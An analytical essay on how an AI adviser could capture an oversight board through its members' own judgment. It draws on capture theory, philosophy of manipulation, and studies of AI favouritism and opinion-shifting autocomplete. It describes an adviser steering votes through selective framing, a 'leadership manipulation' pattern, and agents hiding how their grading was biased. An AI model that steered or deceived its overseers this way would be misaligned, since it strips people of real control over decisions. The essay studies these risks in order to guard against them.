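# How influence that feels like one's own judgment can capture an institution without coercion

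## What does it mean to capture an institution through its members' own judgment?

An oversight body, such as a banking regulator, a safety board or a legislative committee, is a group with formal power to approve, refuse or stop what another party does. Capture is a lasting state in which the body's decisions serve the aims of the party it oversees, or of an adviser, instead of the body's mandate. Capture can be hard to see from outside because the body still meets and issues decisions.

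An institution could be captured by someone who shapes its members' reasoning, even if the members gain nothing, fear nothing and honestly believe in each decision. Most accounts instead explain capture by what the members stand to gain or what they fear.

### Capture as an exchange

The best-known theory of capture comes from economics. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. The state can compel people, which no firm can do, and Stigler listed four uses of this power that an industry will seek: cash subsidies, barriers against new competitors, rules that hold back substitute products or help complementary ones, and fixed prices. In return, the industry gives political parties "votes and resources", including campaign contributions and help with fund-raising. One of Stigler's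 examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, the American airline regulator, which had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

The public puts up with this because each person loses little. Stigler put the cost of American oil import quotas at $5 billion or more a year, but each consumer's share was too small to justify studying oil policy, while refiners had strong reason to study it.

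Stigler did not think that industries always get what they want, and later events counted against the stronger version of his theory. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that the United States deregulated airlines and trucking within about a decade of Stigler's article, even though the theory holds that incumbents value regulation as a barrier to entry. They also doubt some of his evidence. Stigler found that states with longer railway hauls allowed heavier trucks, and inferred that railways had lobbied for tight limits where trucks competed with them on short routes. But states with long hauls may have had fewer people, and so less to fear from heavy trucks.

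Stigler thought the way to get a different commission was to change its political support and reward commissioners "on a basis unrelated to their services to the carriers", and that preaching to them was useless. This is sensible advice if commissioners favor the carriers because of the rewards, but it gives a reformer nothing to change if they do so for other reasons.

In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, the legal scholar James Kwak (2014) examined American financial regulators before the crash of 2007–2008. Traditional theories, as Kwak summarises them, explain capture by material self-interest, including bribes, an agency's dependence on the firms for its funding, pressure through friendly legislators, and the prospect of a better-paid job in the industry. Yet the agencies had relaxed capital requirements for complex financial products, and had let large investment banks use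 their own internal models to calculate their capital, at least partly because the industry had convinced them that deregulation was good for the public. Kwak calls influence through shared identity, status and social ties cultural capture. It can produce the usual results of capture "without there being any actual corruption", as Kwak (2013) wrote in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, though he added that it was hard to distinguish from plain ideology.

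### A board with one adviser

In an invented example, a board of five members decides whether an AI developer may deploy its new systems. The board makes about 40 decisions a year, which leaves roughly six working days for each, and every application contains far more test results and technical argument than five people can read. So the members and their staff rely on one AI adviser to brief them, summarise the files and draft the decisions. More generally, an adviser is any person or AI system that supplies information, drafts, options or recommendations to those who decide. An adviser's lean is the option it favours on a question, whether or not it says so.

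The arrangement is plausible. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) already proposes changes to administrative law for a world in which AI systems play significant roles in agency decisions. A board like this one would also be vulnerable to capture from the start. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely where technology moves fast, resources are concentrated and the industry knows much more than its regulator, and that AI is a prime example of all three conditions.

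Plans for keeping advanced AI safe rely on people who can refuse. The AI company Anthropic, for instance, asks its Claude models not to undermine the ability of legitimate overseers to "adjust, correct, retrain, or shut down AI systems" (reprinted in *Constitutional adapters*, 2026). If the overseers' judgment already follows the system's leanings, that ability protects nobody. This is one way people might lose influence over their institutions in small steps, without anyone seizing power, a process that *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes.

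Capture through the members' own judgment requires that the board's decisions come to follow the adviser's aims, that the members sincerely endorse those decisions, and that nobody threatens, bribes or orders them.

A board has "come to follow" an adviser if it would regularly have decided otherwise, on the same file, had the adviser leaned the other way. This is the counterfactual test. Agreement alone is not enough, because if the adviser favours approval 30 times and the board approves 30 times, the adviser may have been right each time. But if the board's decisions regularly depend on the adviser's lean, and that lean tracks the adviser's own aims or its maker's rather than the merits, the board has kept its formal authority (the right to decide) but lost much of its real authority (effective control over what happens).

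Endorsement is a person's sincere acceptance of a conclusion as their own. A member endorses a decision if they would defend it in private with reasons they believe, but not if they sign it while thinking the adviser is wrong. A member can endorse a decision and still be deferring, which means adopting the position an adviser favors without assessing it independently, because people can defer without knowing it.

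### Threats, payments, lies and arguments

Suppose the developer applies to deploy a system that passed eleven safety tests and failed a twelfth, and a careful board could reasonably decide either way.

In one version of the story, the developer's chief executive tells the board's chair that the board will lose its budget if it refuses approval. The chair believes the system is unsafe but votes to approve it. This is coercion, which means getting someone to act by force or threat, removing or penalising their other options. The chair knows why the vote went that way and could tell an investigator.

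A member may also vote for approval because the developer has hinted at a well-paid job. This kind of bribery need not involve cash. Stigler guessed that so many politicians were lawyers because any business can hire a congressman's law firm, but would have to bribe a congressman who was a physician outright. The benefit can still be found, though, and a member who hopes for it has some reason to distrust their own vote.

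Lying comes closer to this kind of capture. If the developer falsifies the twelfth test, the members approve in good faith, and nobody has threatened or paid them. Strictly, a deceived board could meet all three conditions. But its approval depends on a false statement, which someone can expose by running the test again, and the members would then probably withdraw their approval. The case is harder when every statement in the file is true.

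Ordinary persuasion also leaves people with sincere beliefs. At a public hearing, the developer's engineers argue that the twelfth test measured the wrong thing. They hand over their data, a critic replies, and two members change their minds. This is rational persuasion, which means changing someone's mind with reasons and evidence that they can inspect and reject. Kwak calls such attempts uncontroversial. A board could hardly work without them. Baxter, in *Understanding Regulatory Capture*, argues that constant contact between banks and their supervisors is unavoidable, and even desirable up to a point, because supervisors need the banks' expertise.

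If the same application goes through the AI adviser without a hearing, the briefing opens with the eleven passes. It describes the failure accurately, on page nine, as a result obtained under unusual conditions. It offers three options, with approval subject to monitoring in the middle, and attaches a draft decision for that option only. A member reads the briefing, thinks about it for an evening and votes to approve. The same member would have voted to refuse if the briefing had opened with the failure. Nothing in the briefing was false, and nobody pressured anyone. This may or may not count as manipulation, meaning influence that bypasses or corrupts a person's reasoning, because philosophers dispute the definition. Either way, one such vote would not amount to capture, though a run of them in the same direction, year after year, might.

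### Who, if anyone, is steering

The most obvious source of such influence is the AI itself. A misaligned AI, meaning one whose behaviour serves aims that its developers or users did not intend, might favour decisions that give it more freedom. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026), a catalogue of behaviours that evaluators can test for, includes "leadership manipulation", in which a model identifies the key decision-makers and adapts its communications to each of them so that they loosen safety measures. Regulators who rely on AI for analysis are among those at risk. The entry does not report an observed case.

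An official, or the company that built the AI adviser, could also exert influence through it by secretly training it to favour their interests. *AI-enabled coups* compares such a system to a human spy, who pretends to be loyal to one side while serving another, and treats leaders inside AI projects as the greatest concern. People can also exert this kind of influence without AI, as the bankers in Kwak's account did.

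There is some evidence that AI models favour their makers. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, and scored how favourably each model treated each company. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI treated their own maker's controversies more favourably than other companies'. On a scale where 1 would mean total partiality towards the maker, xAI's models scored 0.15. Models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no such pattern. When asked whether OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek had improperly harvested its data was a reason to regulate DeepSeek more, DeepSeek's model answered that the allegation alone was not. That answer is defensible, which is a problem because the favouritism shows up only in statistics over many answers. Finke and Casper could not tell whether the developers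 had intended the favouritism, had caused it by accident, or had ended up with models whose goals diverge from what society wants.

For the five-member board, the cause of an AI adviser's lean may not matter much, since an unintended lean can change a vote as easily as a planned one. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) reports a lean toward AI, which is directly relevant to a board judging AI. When 11 models were asked open questions, such as what to study or where to invest, AI appeared in 75% of their lists of five recommendations, usually in first place. That alone doesn't prove bias, because nobody knows how often AI ought to appear, but a salary experiment gives stronger evidence. Changing only a job's title to an AI-related one raised the models' pay estimates by about 10%, while the real difference between matched jobs was under 3%. An adviser that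 overrates AI salaries might also overrate the benefits of deploying an AI system, although the experiment did not test that.

The developer's own products may raise a sharper difficulty. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, had coding agents grade answers that all came from one model but were labelled with different models' names. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, gave higher marks to answers labelled as Claude's than to those labelled as OpenAI's GPT-4o's. OpenAI's agent, Codex, favoured the GPT-4o label on one of two sets of answers. In their reports to the user, the agents mostly gave no hint that the labels had affected the grades. An instruction to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. Across the whole study, the biases were often small, and none of the tasks was a high-stakes real-world decision.

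Merely whom a model reports to might bias its advice. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) asked eight models whether a fictional company should cut its investment spending, when a cut could win the chief executive a bonus. The models were told to be objective, and their job descriptions differed only in whom they reported to. When the bonus was at stake, models reporting to the chief executive raised their recommended cut by 8.1 percentage points, against 4.3 points for models reporting to an outside auditor. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.065), three of the eight models showed no significant effect even when they reported to the chief executive, and most of the eight were small or older models. A follow-up with four models gave firmer support. The recommended cut rose by 12.2 points when the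 bonus went to the model's own supervisor and by 4.2 points when it went to another executive.

### Does capture need a culprit?

On one standard definition, a board that follows an unintended bias is not captured. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reserve the word for regulation that is repeatedly turned away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry "by the intent and action of the industry itself". They set this high bar because they think people diagnose capture far too readily. Their cautionary example is an 1892 letter in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the new Interstate Commerce Commission, since the older it got, the more it would take "the business and railroad view of things". The letter shows only that a lawyer with a stake in the outcome expected the railroads to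 capture the commission, though writers have quoted it ever since as proof that they did.

The wider definition used here does not require intent, because a board that no longer serves its mandate fails the public whether or not anybody planned it. The drawback is that accusations become easier to make. To count as capture, an adviser's lean has to change the board's decisions repeatedly and away from the mandate. Showing that the lean exists, or that the board usually agrees with it, is not enough.

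Carpenter and Moss also argue that capture comes in degrees. Under weak capture, special interests reduce the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the regulation were scrapped or replaced entirely. If an adviser sways two borderline approvals among the 40 decisions a board makes each year, the board may still be well worth keeping. That judgment changes if one of those approvals is for a system that could cause a catastrophe, even if the other 38 decisions are sound.

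## When is influence wrongful if the person influenced agrees with the result?

In the invented example, a board member approved a system after reading a briefing that put its one failed safety test on page nine. Suppose a colleague later shows her how the adviser arranged the pages, and she still agrees with her vote. She also could have turned to page nine first, so it isn't obvious that anyone has wronged her. But she would have voted the other way if the briefing had opened with the failure, and the adviser may have known that.

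Philosophers would mostly treat this as a question about manipulation.

### Three accounts of manipulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists ten ways in which a man called Irving might change Tonya's plans after argument has failed. He might exaggerate the advantages of what he wants, nag her, make her feel guilty, or make her doubt her own judgment so that she relies on his. Manipulation is hard to define because people use the word for all of these tactics, though some need secrecy and others work in plain sight.

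In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as covertly subverting someone's power to decide. Unlike coerced people, manipulated people don't fully know why they acted. In one of their examples, you love martinis and plan to spend the evening drinking, although you agree that you shouldn't. Your friends secretly arrange to share articles about alcohol and weight gain where you will see them, and you decide not to drink. Susser and colleagues count this as manipulation, even though you made a better decision by your own standards. They would presumably judge the page-nine briefing the same way if the adviser had arranged it to win approval and the member couldn't easily have noticed.

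The main counterexample to the hidden-influence view is the guilt trip. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, borrows one from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father thinks is too dangerous. All weekend he tells her that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. He hides nothing, yet he seems to manipulate her. Klenk also objects that the view makes manipulation depend on how alert the victim is. If a buyer sees through a car salesman's appeal to pride, the view implies that the salesman didn't manipulate him. A defender can answer that the salesman tried and failed, like a liar whom nobody believes. That seems right, but it doesn't explain Janice's case, in which the father's influence was open and still worked.

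Robert Noggle's 1996 account of manipulation starts from the idea that beliefs, desires and emotions have standards to meet. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't fit the situation, and a person's attention if it dwells on something of little relevance to the choice. Noggle defines manipulating people as trying to make their states of mind fall short in one of these ways. His account fits the briefing well, because everything the member believed was true, but she was focusing on eleven passes when she should have been focusing on one failure.

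Susser and colleagues reply with a second martini story. This time you ought not to drink, and your friends openly set the finest martinis in front of you. They make you want something you shouldn't, but you can see what they are doing, and if you drink, you have chosen to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the opposite problem, that people who give in to nagging may have no false beliefs or misplaced emotions. In 2025 Noggle widened the account to cover any influence that works by inducing a mistake, including the mistake of acting against one's better judgment.

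Accounts of manipulation also differ on whose standards determine whether the induced state is faulty. In Noggle's original version, manipulators try to induce a state that they regard as faulty. Others say that the state must actually be faulty, whatever the influencer thinks. An AI adviser that overrated the benefits of deploying AI, and passed on its estimate in good faith, would not be manipulative on the first view but might be on the second.

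Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. You manipulate people if you want them to do, think or feel something, and you choose a method without regard to whether it shows them any reasons they have for doing so. One test is whether you would have chosen the same method if it had revealed no reasons. Klenk applies this to reminders from Headspace, a meditation app. The designers manipulated users if they only wanted them to use the app more, but not if they chose the reminders to show users why meditating is worthwhile. Janice's father probably counts as a manipulator too, because he was trying to make her feel guilty, not to inform her about New York. Carelessness doesn't require a plan to mislead anyone, so the account is easier to extend to software.

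But the account also implies that a parent manipulates a child who is too young to reason with by making a game of putting on a coat, and that many ordinary sellers manipulate their customers. Klenk accepts this and replies that manipulation isn't always wrong. This is consistent, but it means that even if the briefing was manipulative, the member may not have a complaint.

AI developers have begun to build such definitions into their tests. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines manipulation as deliberately bypassing or weakening someone's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. It separates process harm, which manipulation always does, from outcome harm, which occurs when people change their beliefs or behaviour to their own detriment. The European Union's AI Act,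 by contrast, prohibits manipulation only when it causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Under the study's definition, the board member could be content with the outcome and still have suffered a process harm.

Their experiment also shows how hard it is to say where manipulation begins. The comparison group read information cards instead of talking to the AI, and the researchers had picked cards that favoured one option. So they measured the AI's influence against that of one-sided selection, which is close to what the adviser did to the board member.

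### Being brought to want what serves someone else

Political theorists have asked a similar question about whole populations. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), Steven Lukes distinguished three dimensions of power. The first and most visible is the power to win open disputes. The second is the power to keep an issue off the agenda, so that nobody votes on it. The third is the power to shape what people want, so that they have no grievance to raise.

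Lukes took one example from the political scientist Matthew Crenson, who had compared two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago passed air pollution controls in 1949, but Gary, which U.S. Steel had built and dominated, did not do so until 1962. The company did not have to campaign much against controls in Gary, because for years hardly anyone there pressed for them. Lukes thought it safe to assume that people would rather not breathe poisoned air, so he did not take their silence as a sign of consent.

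A developer would have this third kind of power over the safety board if the members came to want the same approvals it did. The developer would not need to win an argument with them, because they would already agree.

If power has shaped what people want, an outsider can't discover this by asking them. Lukes appealed instead to their real interests, roughly what they would choose if they were free of that power. Critics object that this lets an observer overrule what people say they want. Anyone who dislikes how workers vote or what shoppers buy can attribute it to domination, then treat their protests as further evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the related point that people could undermine autonomous choice, especially outside the elite, by invoking the idea that manipulation undermines it. In the second edition (2005), Lukes conceded that one person can have power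 over others and use it in their interests.

This objection is much weaker for an oversight body than for a town. The board's members are applying a mandate that somebody else gave them, not deciding how to live their own lives, so an observer can ask whether their decisions serve that mandate without claiming to know what they really want. If the law requires the board to refuse any system with an unexplained safety failure, anyone can compare the board's decisions with the law. But many mandates are vaguer. If the law requires a reasonable balance between safety and innovation, the observer has to decide what is reasonable, and may accuse a board of capture merely for striking a different balance.

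### Why endorsement does not settle the matter

The simplest defence of the board member's vote is that it was her own. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that a desire is your own if you endorse it on reflection. He imagined two drug addicts with the same craving. One hates it and wishes it had no power over him, while the other is glad to have it. Only the willing addict has made the craving his own, because he wants it to be the desire that moves him.

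Frankfurt went on to argue that it doesn't matter how a person came to have the desire or to endorse it. One reason to accept this is that people get their values from parents, teachers and accidents of birth. If a desire had to have no outside source to be one's own, nobody would have desires of their own.

Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) contains the best-known reply to the view that people are autonomous if they endorse their own values on reflection. Ann is a philosopher who works extremely hard and, on reflection, is happy to live that way. Beth is just as talented but has other interests. Their dean wants more work out of Beth, and hires experts who secretly give her Ann's values overnight. Beth wakes up eager to work, thinks it over and wholeheartedly endorses her new life. On that view, Beth would be as autonomous as Ann. Mele thinks she plainly isn't, and that the difference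 must lie in how each of them came to have her values.

Unlike Beth, the board members are not having their values changed overnight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls cases like hers global manipulation, to distinguish them from everyday tactics such as guilt trips, and notes that few philosophers have explored how the two are related. But one feature of Beth's case could arise on a board in a milder form. Beth's check on her new desires fails because the experts also changed the values she checks them against. If an adviser drafts the board's decisions and, over the years, also drafts the criteria by which the board reviews them, the members may reflect carefully and find nothing wrong.

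John Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) defines autonomy partly by how a desire developed. On this view, you are autonomous with respect to a desire if you did not resist its development when you paid attention to how it was forming, or would not have resisted if you had paid attention. You must also be at least minimally rational, and nothing may have impaired your ability to reflect. Beth fails this test because she would have resisted the experts. The board member also fails if she would have objected, while reading the briefing, to how it was arranged, even if she still agrees with her vote.

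The historical view has its own difficulties. A pianist may resent the parents who forced her to practise, and would have resisted if she could, yet it would be odd to tell her at fifty that her love of music isn't hers. Someone brought up to trust every authority might resist no influence, however wrongful. The view also leaves open which version of a person should judge the influence, since the new Beth may be grateful to the dean.

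Sarah Buss (2005) doubts that autonomy explains what is wrong with manipulation. She argues that manipulated people still make their own choices, and that much manipulation is harmless or even welcome, as in courtship. Massimo Renzo (2025) thinks manipulation is objectionable because its targets make their own choices. The manipulator needs the target's reasoning and uses it for someone else's ends. If Renzo is right, we should expect successful manipulation to produce sincere agreement. Honest persuasion also produces sincere agreement, so an institution's member agreeing with a result is poor evidence of whether she was manipulated or persuaded.

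A person's later satisfaction is also weak evidence that the influence on her was legitimate. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) uses the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between opting for a future, which means facing a large choice as one's own, and drifting into it. People can drift into a life they enjoy or opt for one that makes them miserable, so the outcome doesn't show how they got there. Ji worries that AI advice can make drifting look like opting, because the person still picks from a list and doesn't feel forced. The paper discusses careers and other life choices, and it offers an argument rather than experimental evidence, but the same problem may arise in institutions. A board that has approved thirty systems without an accident may be satisfied for reasons that have little to do with how it made those decisions.

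When someone decides on behalf of others, influencing her may also wrong them, even if she agrees with the result. Sophie Gibert (2023) argues that manipulation, when it is wrong, is wrong only because it infringes some other right. Not everyone accepts this, but it is useful for thinking about the board. The member may have a right to an honest briefing, which she can perhaps waive if she doesn't mind what happened. But she has no authority to waive the public's separate claim that the board apply its mandate.

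### Three tests and four advisers

People who run oversight bodies have to make decisions before philosophers agree on what makes influence wrongful. The literature suggests three practical tests, though none is a complete theory.

The disclosure test is whether the influence would still work if the adviser revealed exactly what it was doing and why. The counterfactual test is the one used earlier to tell whether a board follows its adviser. A test of reasoning quality instead assesses whether the person influenced considered what was relevant, gave it suitable weight and could answer the best objection. The tests can give different results for the same adviser, as the four cases below illustrate.

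| Adviser | Would the influence survive disclosure? | Would the decision stay the same if the adviser leaned the other way? | Does the member reason well? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good teacher | Yes | Often not, at first | Yes |
| Open advocate | Yes | More likely if an opponent replies | Depends on the hearing |
| Honest adviser with an arbitrary lean | Partly | No | Yes |
| Adviser who selects true facts | Usually not | No | Yes from the facts she has, no overall |

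Suppose a specialist spends a month teaching the board to read safety tests. Members who used to count passes now ask how demanding each test was, and they refuse a system they would once have approved. The specialist would willingly explain every step of the course. But beginners depend on their teachers, and if the specialist had taught them to ignore isolated failures, they would probably have believed that too. So the counterfactual test by itself would condemn good teaching. Good teaching differs from wrongful influence partly because a good teacher favours a view on the strength of the evidence. Students should also depend less on the teacher as they learn enough to catch the teacher's mistakes. A board could check for this by repeating the counterfactual test a year later.

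Teachers sometimes fail the disclosure test too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that later opens up careers for her and improves her capacity for critical reflection. She may end up grateful and more autonomous, though the manipulation might have failed if the teacher had explained it at the time.

An open advocate, such as the developer's engineer at a public hearing, has nothing to disclose because everyone knows who pays her and what she wants. If a competent critic replies, the outcome depends less on her bias, and the members probably reason better for having heard both. But influence can be open and still wrongful. Janice's father was also an open advocate, and the problem with his influence was how it affected her reasoning.

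The tests conflict most sharply over an honest adviser who favours one side for an arbitrary reason. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the adviser favours approval or refusal, much as researchers have assigned leans at random in an experiment. The adviser makes the best honest case for that side, using only arguments that stand up to checking. The member understands the arguments, weighs the objections and reaches a conclusion that a careful person could defend. Her reasoning is good, but she would have voted the other way if the coin had landed differently.

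Disclosure gives a mixed result when a coin picks the adviser's side. The adviser recommends approval half the time whether the system is safe or unsafe, so the recommendation is no evidence of safety, and a member who knew about the coin should ignore it. She can still check the arguments herself, and they remain sound. But she should remember that she would have heard equally good arguments for refusal if the coin had landed the other way.

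It is hard to say that anyone has manipulated her. On Noggle's account, the adviser has not tried to induce a faulty state of mind, and on Klenk's, it has chosen a method that does show her reasons. Only the hidden-influence account gives her much reason to complain, and only if the adviser concealed the coin. But a board that decided this way every week would in effect be deciding by coin toss. An institution can therefore be captured without anyone being manipulated, and a board could remove every manipulator and still lose control of its decisions.

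The page-nine briefing came from an adviser that selects only true facts. Selection can steer people even when the information is useful. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that nutrition labels may lead shoppers to choose food by health instead of taste. Economists have modelled how far true information alone can move a rational person. The board member drew sound inferences from what she attended to, so whether she reasoned well depends on whether gathering evidence counts as part of reasoning. For an oversight body, it surely should. Disclosure works better here, because if the adviser had written that it put the failure on page nine to keep the board member from refusing, she would have turned straight there.

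The adviser's one decent defence is that every briefing has to open with something. People who defend nudges, meaning small changes in how someone presents a choice, often argue like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of a man on a crowded subway train who is bound to bump into other passengers, but who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. He can't excuse that bump by saying that some bumping was inevitable. Similarly, an adviser has to put the pages in some order, but is still responsible for choosing an order to get a particular vote.

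### What developers tell their models

AI companies now publish rules for how their models should influence people, and those rules draw on some of the same ideas. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude not to exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's reason, and to appeal to emotion only where the appeal is accurate and relevant. Claude is also meant to apply the disclosure test to itself. If it would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, it should take that as a sign that something has probably gone wrong. Anthropic also rules out deliberately creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing, so Claude would break the rules if it arranged the page-nine briefing to mislead the board.

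OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists human agency among the five values that organise the new version. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

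The passage closest to the problem of endorsement is OpenAI's warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", quoted in Mowshowitz's commentary *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). The critics make the same complaint about Lukes. OpenAI says the model may point out overlooked consequences and help people reflect, for example before they send an angry email, but it must not treat its prediction of what they would decide as their decision.

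That rule is sensible for a single user with an email, but it is harder to apply to a board, because a model that chooses which overlooked consequences to point out is also selecting true facts. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons at once, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

Both companies' rules also work best on influence that the model can recognise. A model with the kind of bias towards its own maker that Finke and Casper found could try to follow every rule on influence and still push a board in one direction, because it can't disclose a bias it hasn't detected.

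## How can a conclusion shaped by an adviser feel like one's own?

The board member who read about eleven passes before the one failure did her own thinking. She compared options and looked for problems, and nobody hurried her. But before she began, the adviser had shaped what she would think about, and it kept contributing until she voted.

### One decision, from question to vote

Suppose the file on this system runs to 3,000 pages, and the adviser's first job is to list the questions the board should settle. It proposes five, including whether the developer's monitoring plan is adequate and whether the system's benefits justify some risk. The list omits whether the flaw behind the twelfth failure could have escaped the other eleven tests. The member spends a day on the five questions and answers them well. She has no particular reason to think of a sixth, because nothing in front of her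 mentions it.

There is some direct evidence that AI suggestions can set the topics people think about. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,291 sessions in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society. About two-thirds of the writers had an autocomplete tool that favoured one side. If the tool suggested a topic at least once, the odds that the essay covered it were about four times as high. Counting only the words people typed themselves, the odds were still 65% higher. Some of this link probably arises because autocomplete continues what the writer has already started. But people randomly assigned the tool critical of social media wrote more about addiction and loneliness than those assigned the favourable one.

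Bhat and colleagues also interviewed 19 writers while replaying their sessions to them. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted several critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Another disliked the tool's cheerful view and argued against it, so they still wrote about the points it had raised. According to Bhat and colleagues, writers stopped asking themselves what they thought and started asking whether they agreed with the suggestion. The change is easy to miss because both questions take thought.

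Next, the adviser condenses the 3,000 pages to 40. The member checks six statements in the summary against the file, and all six are accurate. She has been diligent, and the check should increase her confidence in what the summary includes, but she learns little from it about what the adviser left out.

The adviser then lists the options: approve, approve with monitoring, or refuse. She weighs them and prefers to approve with monitoring. The list could have included postponing the decision until the developer explains the twelfth test, and she might have preferred that. She does choose, but only among the options she can see. This point and the one about summaries are inferences, because the experiments described here mostly tested AI that helps people write, not AI that briefs them.

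The evidence is better for what happens when she edits the draft decision. She spends an afternoon cutting a paragraph that oversells the system and adding a requirement for monthly reports, until the draft sounds like her. One writer interviewed by Bhat and colleagues accepted the phrase "overall, social media is good for society" and then deleted "overall", unsure that the benefits outweighed the harms. The edit weakened the claim but didn't remove it. Writers often changed the wording or added an example from their own lives but kept the tool's main idea. They felt in control because they could change or delete anything, but they had no say in which ideas the tool offered them.

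Whether a conclusion feels like one's own depends partly on the tool's design. *AnchoredAI* (2025) compared a chat window with an interface that attaches the AI's comments to particular passages of the writer's text. People with attached comments pasted in fewer words, changed less of the document and felt more like its author, and their revisions were about as good. So it would probably help if the member wrote the first draft and the adviser commented on it. The comments could still steer her, though. Requarth (2026) worries, in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, that a problem becomes prominent once an AI has pointed it out, even if the writer rejects the proposed fix.

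Before voting, the member asks for the best objections to approval. The adviser gives her three, with answers. One is that a failed test looks bad to the public, which is a weak version of the objection that should worry her. She thinks of a fourth herself, about the cost of monitoring, and the adviser has a good answer to that too. She now feels she has tested her decision, and she partly has. This is again inference, but people probably search less hard for objections once they have seen several answered.

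### What biased autocomplete does to opinions

Two sets of experiments suggest that a writing tool can change what people think as well as what they write. An adviser that does both matters more than one that changes only what a member writes.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone, and the others received suggestions from GPT-3, an early language model, set up to argue for one side or the other. People with the favourable tool were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that social media is good. In a survey afterwards, 45% of them said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The difference in attitudes was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, but most people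 spent only a few minutes on the task.

Haste explains part of the effect on the essays, since the fastest writers followed the tool most closely. But people who spent four to six minutes writing also wrote more in line with it. Few people noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced, including only 30% of those who disagreed with it. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) quotes Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, as saying that co-writing "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded".

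Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch, Naaman and others published a larger study in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments with 2,582 people. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to search the data for a result afterwards.

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes a first experiment in which 1,485 participants wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. One group wrote alone. Another got suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had told to favour testing, and could accept them by pressing the tab key. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing, but had no autocomplete. Everyone then gave their opinion on testing in a survey that also asked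 about unrelated topics, to disguise its purpose.

On a five-point scale, people who had used the biased tool ended up almost half a point closer to its position than people who had written alone. That is about half the distance from "not sure" to the next answer. A shift that size could change the vote of a nearly undecided member, but probably not that of a member with a firm view.

The tool also influenced people more than the list of arguments did. This is the most important result for the board because it suggests that something about writing alongside the suggestions influences people beyond any new arguments they learn.

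About 30% of the people with the tool accepted none of its suggestions, and their attitudes shifted too. This could still be consistent with the idea that writing is what matters, because someone can reject a suggestion and still write about its topic in their own words, as Bhat and colleagues found. The comparison is also less reliable than the main one, since people who reject every suggestion may differ from other people to begin with.

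In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before they wrote, so the researchers could measure how much each person's views changed. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking, and the tool ran on GPT-4. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes a participant who typed "In my view", which the tool continued with an argument that the death penalty breaches the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishment. The attitudes of people who used the tool again moved towards its side, while those of people who wrote alone did not shift.

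About three-quarters of the people who had AI help called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Most also denied that the tool had influenced their thinking or their arguments.

The researchers expected a warning to help, because warnings have had some success against misinformation. They told some participants before writing that the tool was biased, and told others straight afterwards. Neither warning reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," Naaman says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. This suggests that printing a similar notice on a board's briefings may not protect the board. A more specific disclosure might still work, because a general notice of bias doesn't tell readers which argument the tool left out.

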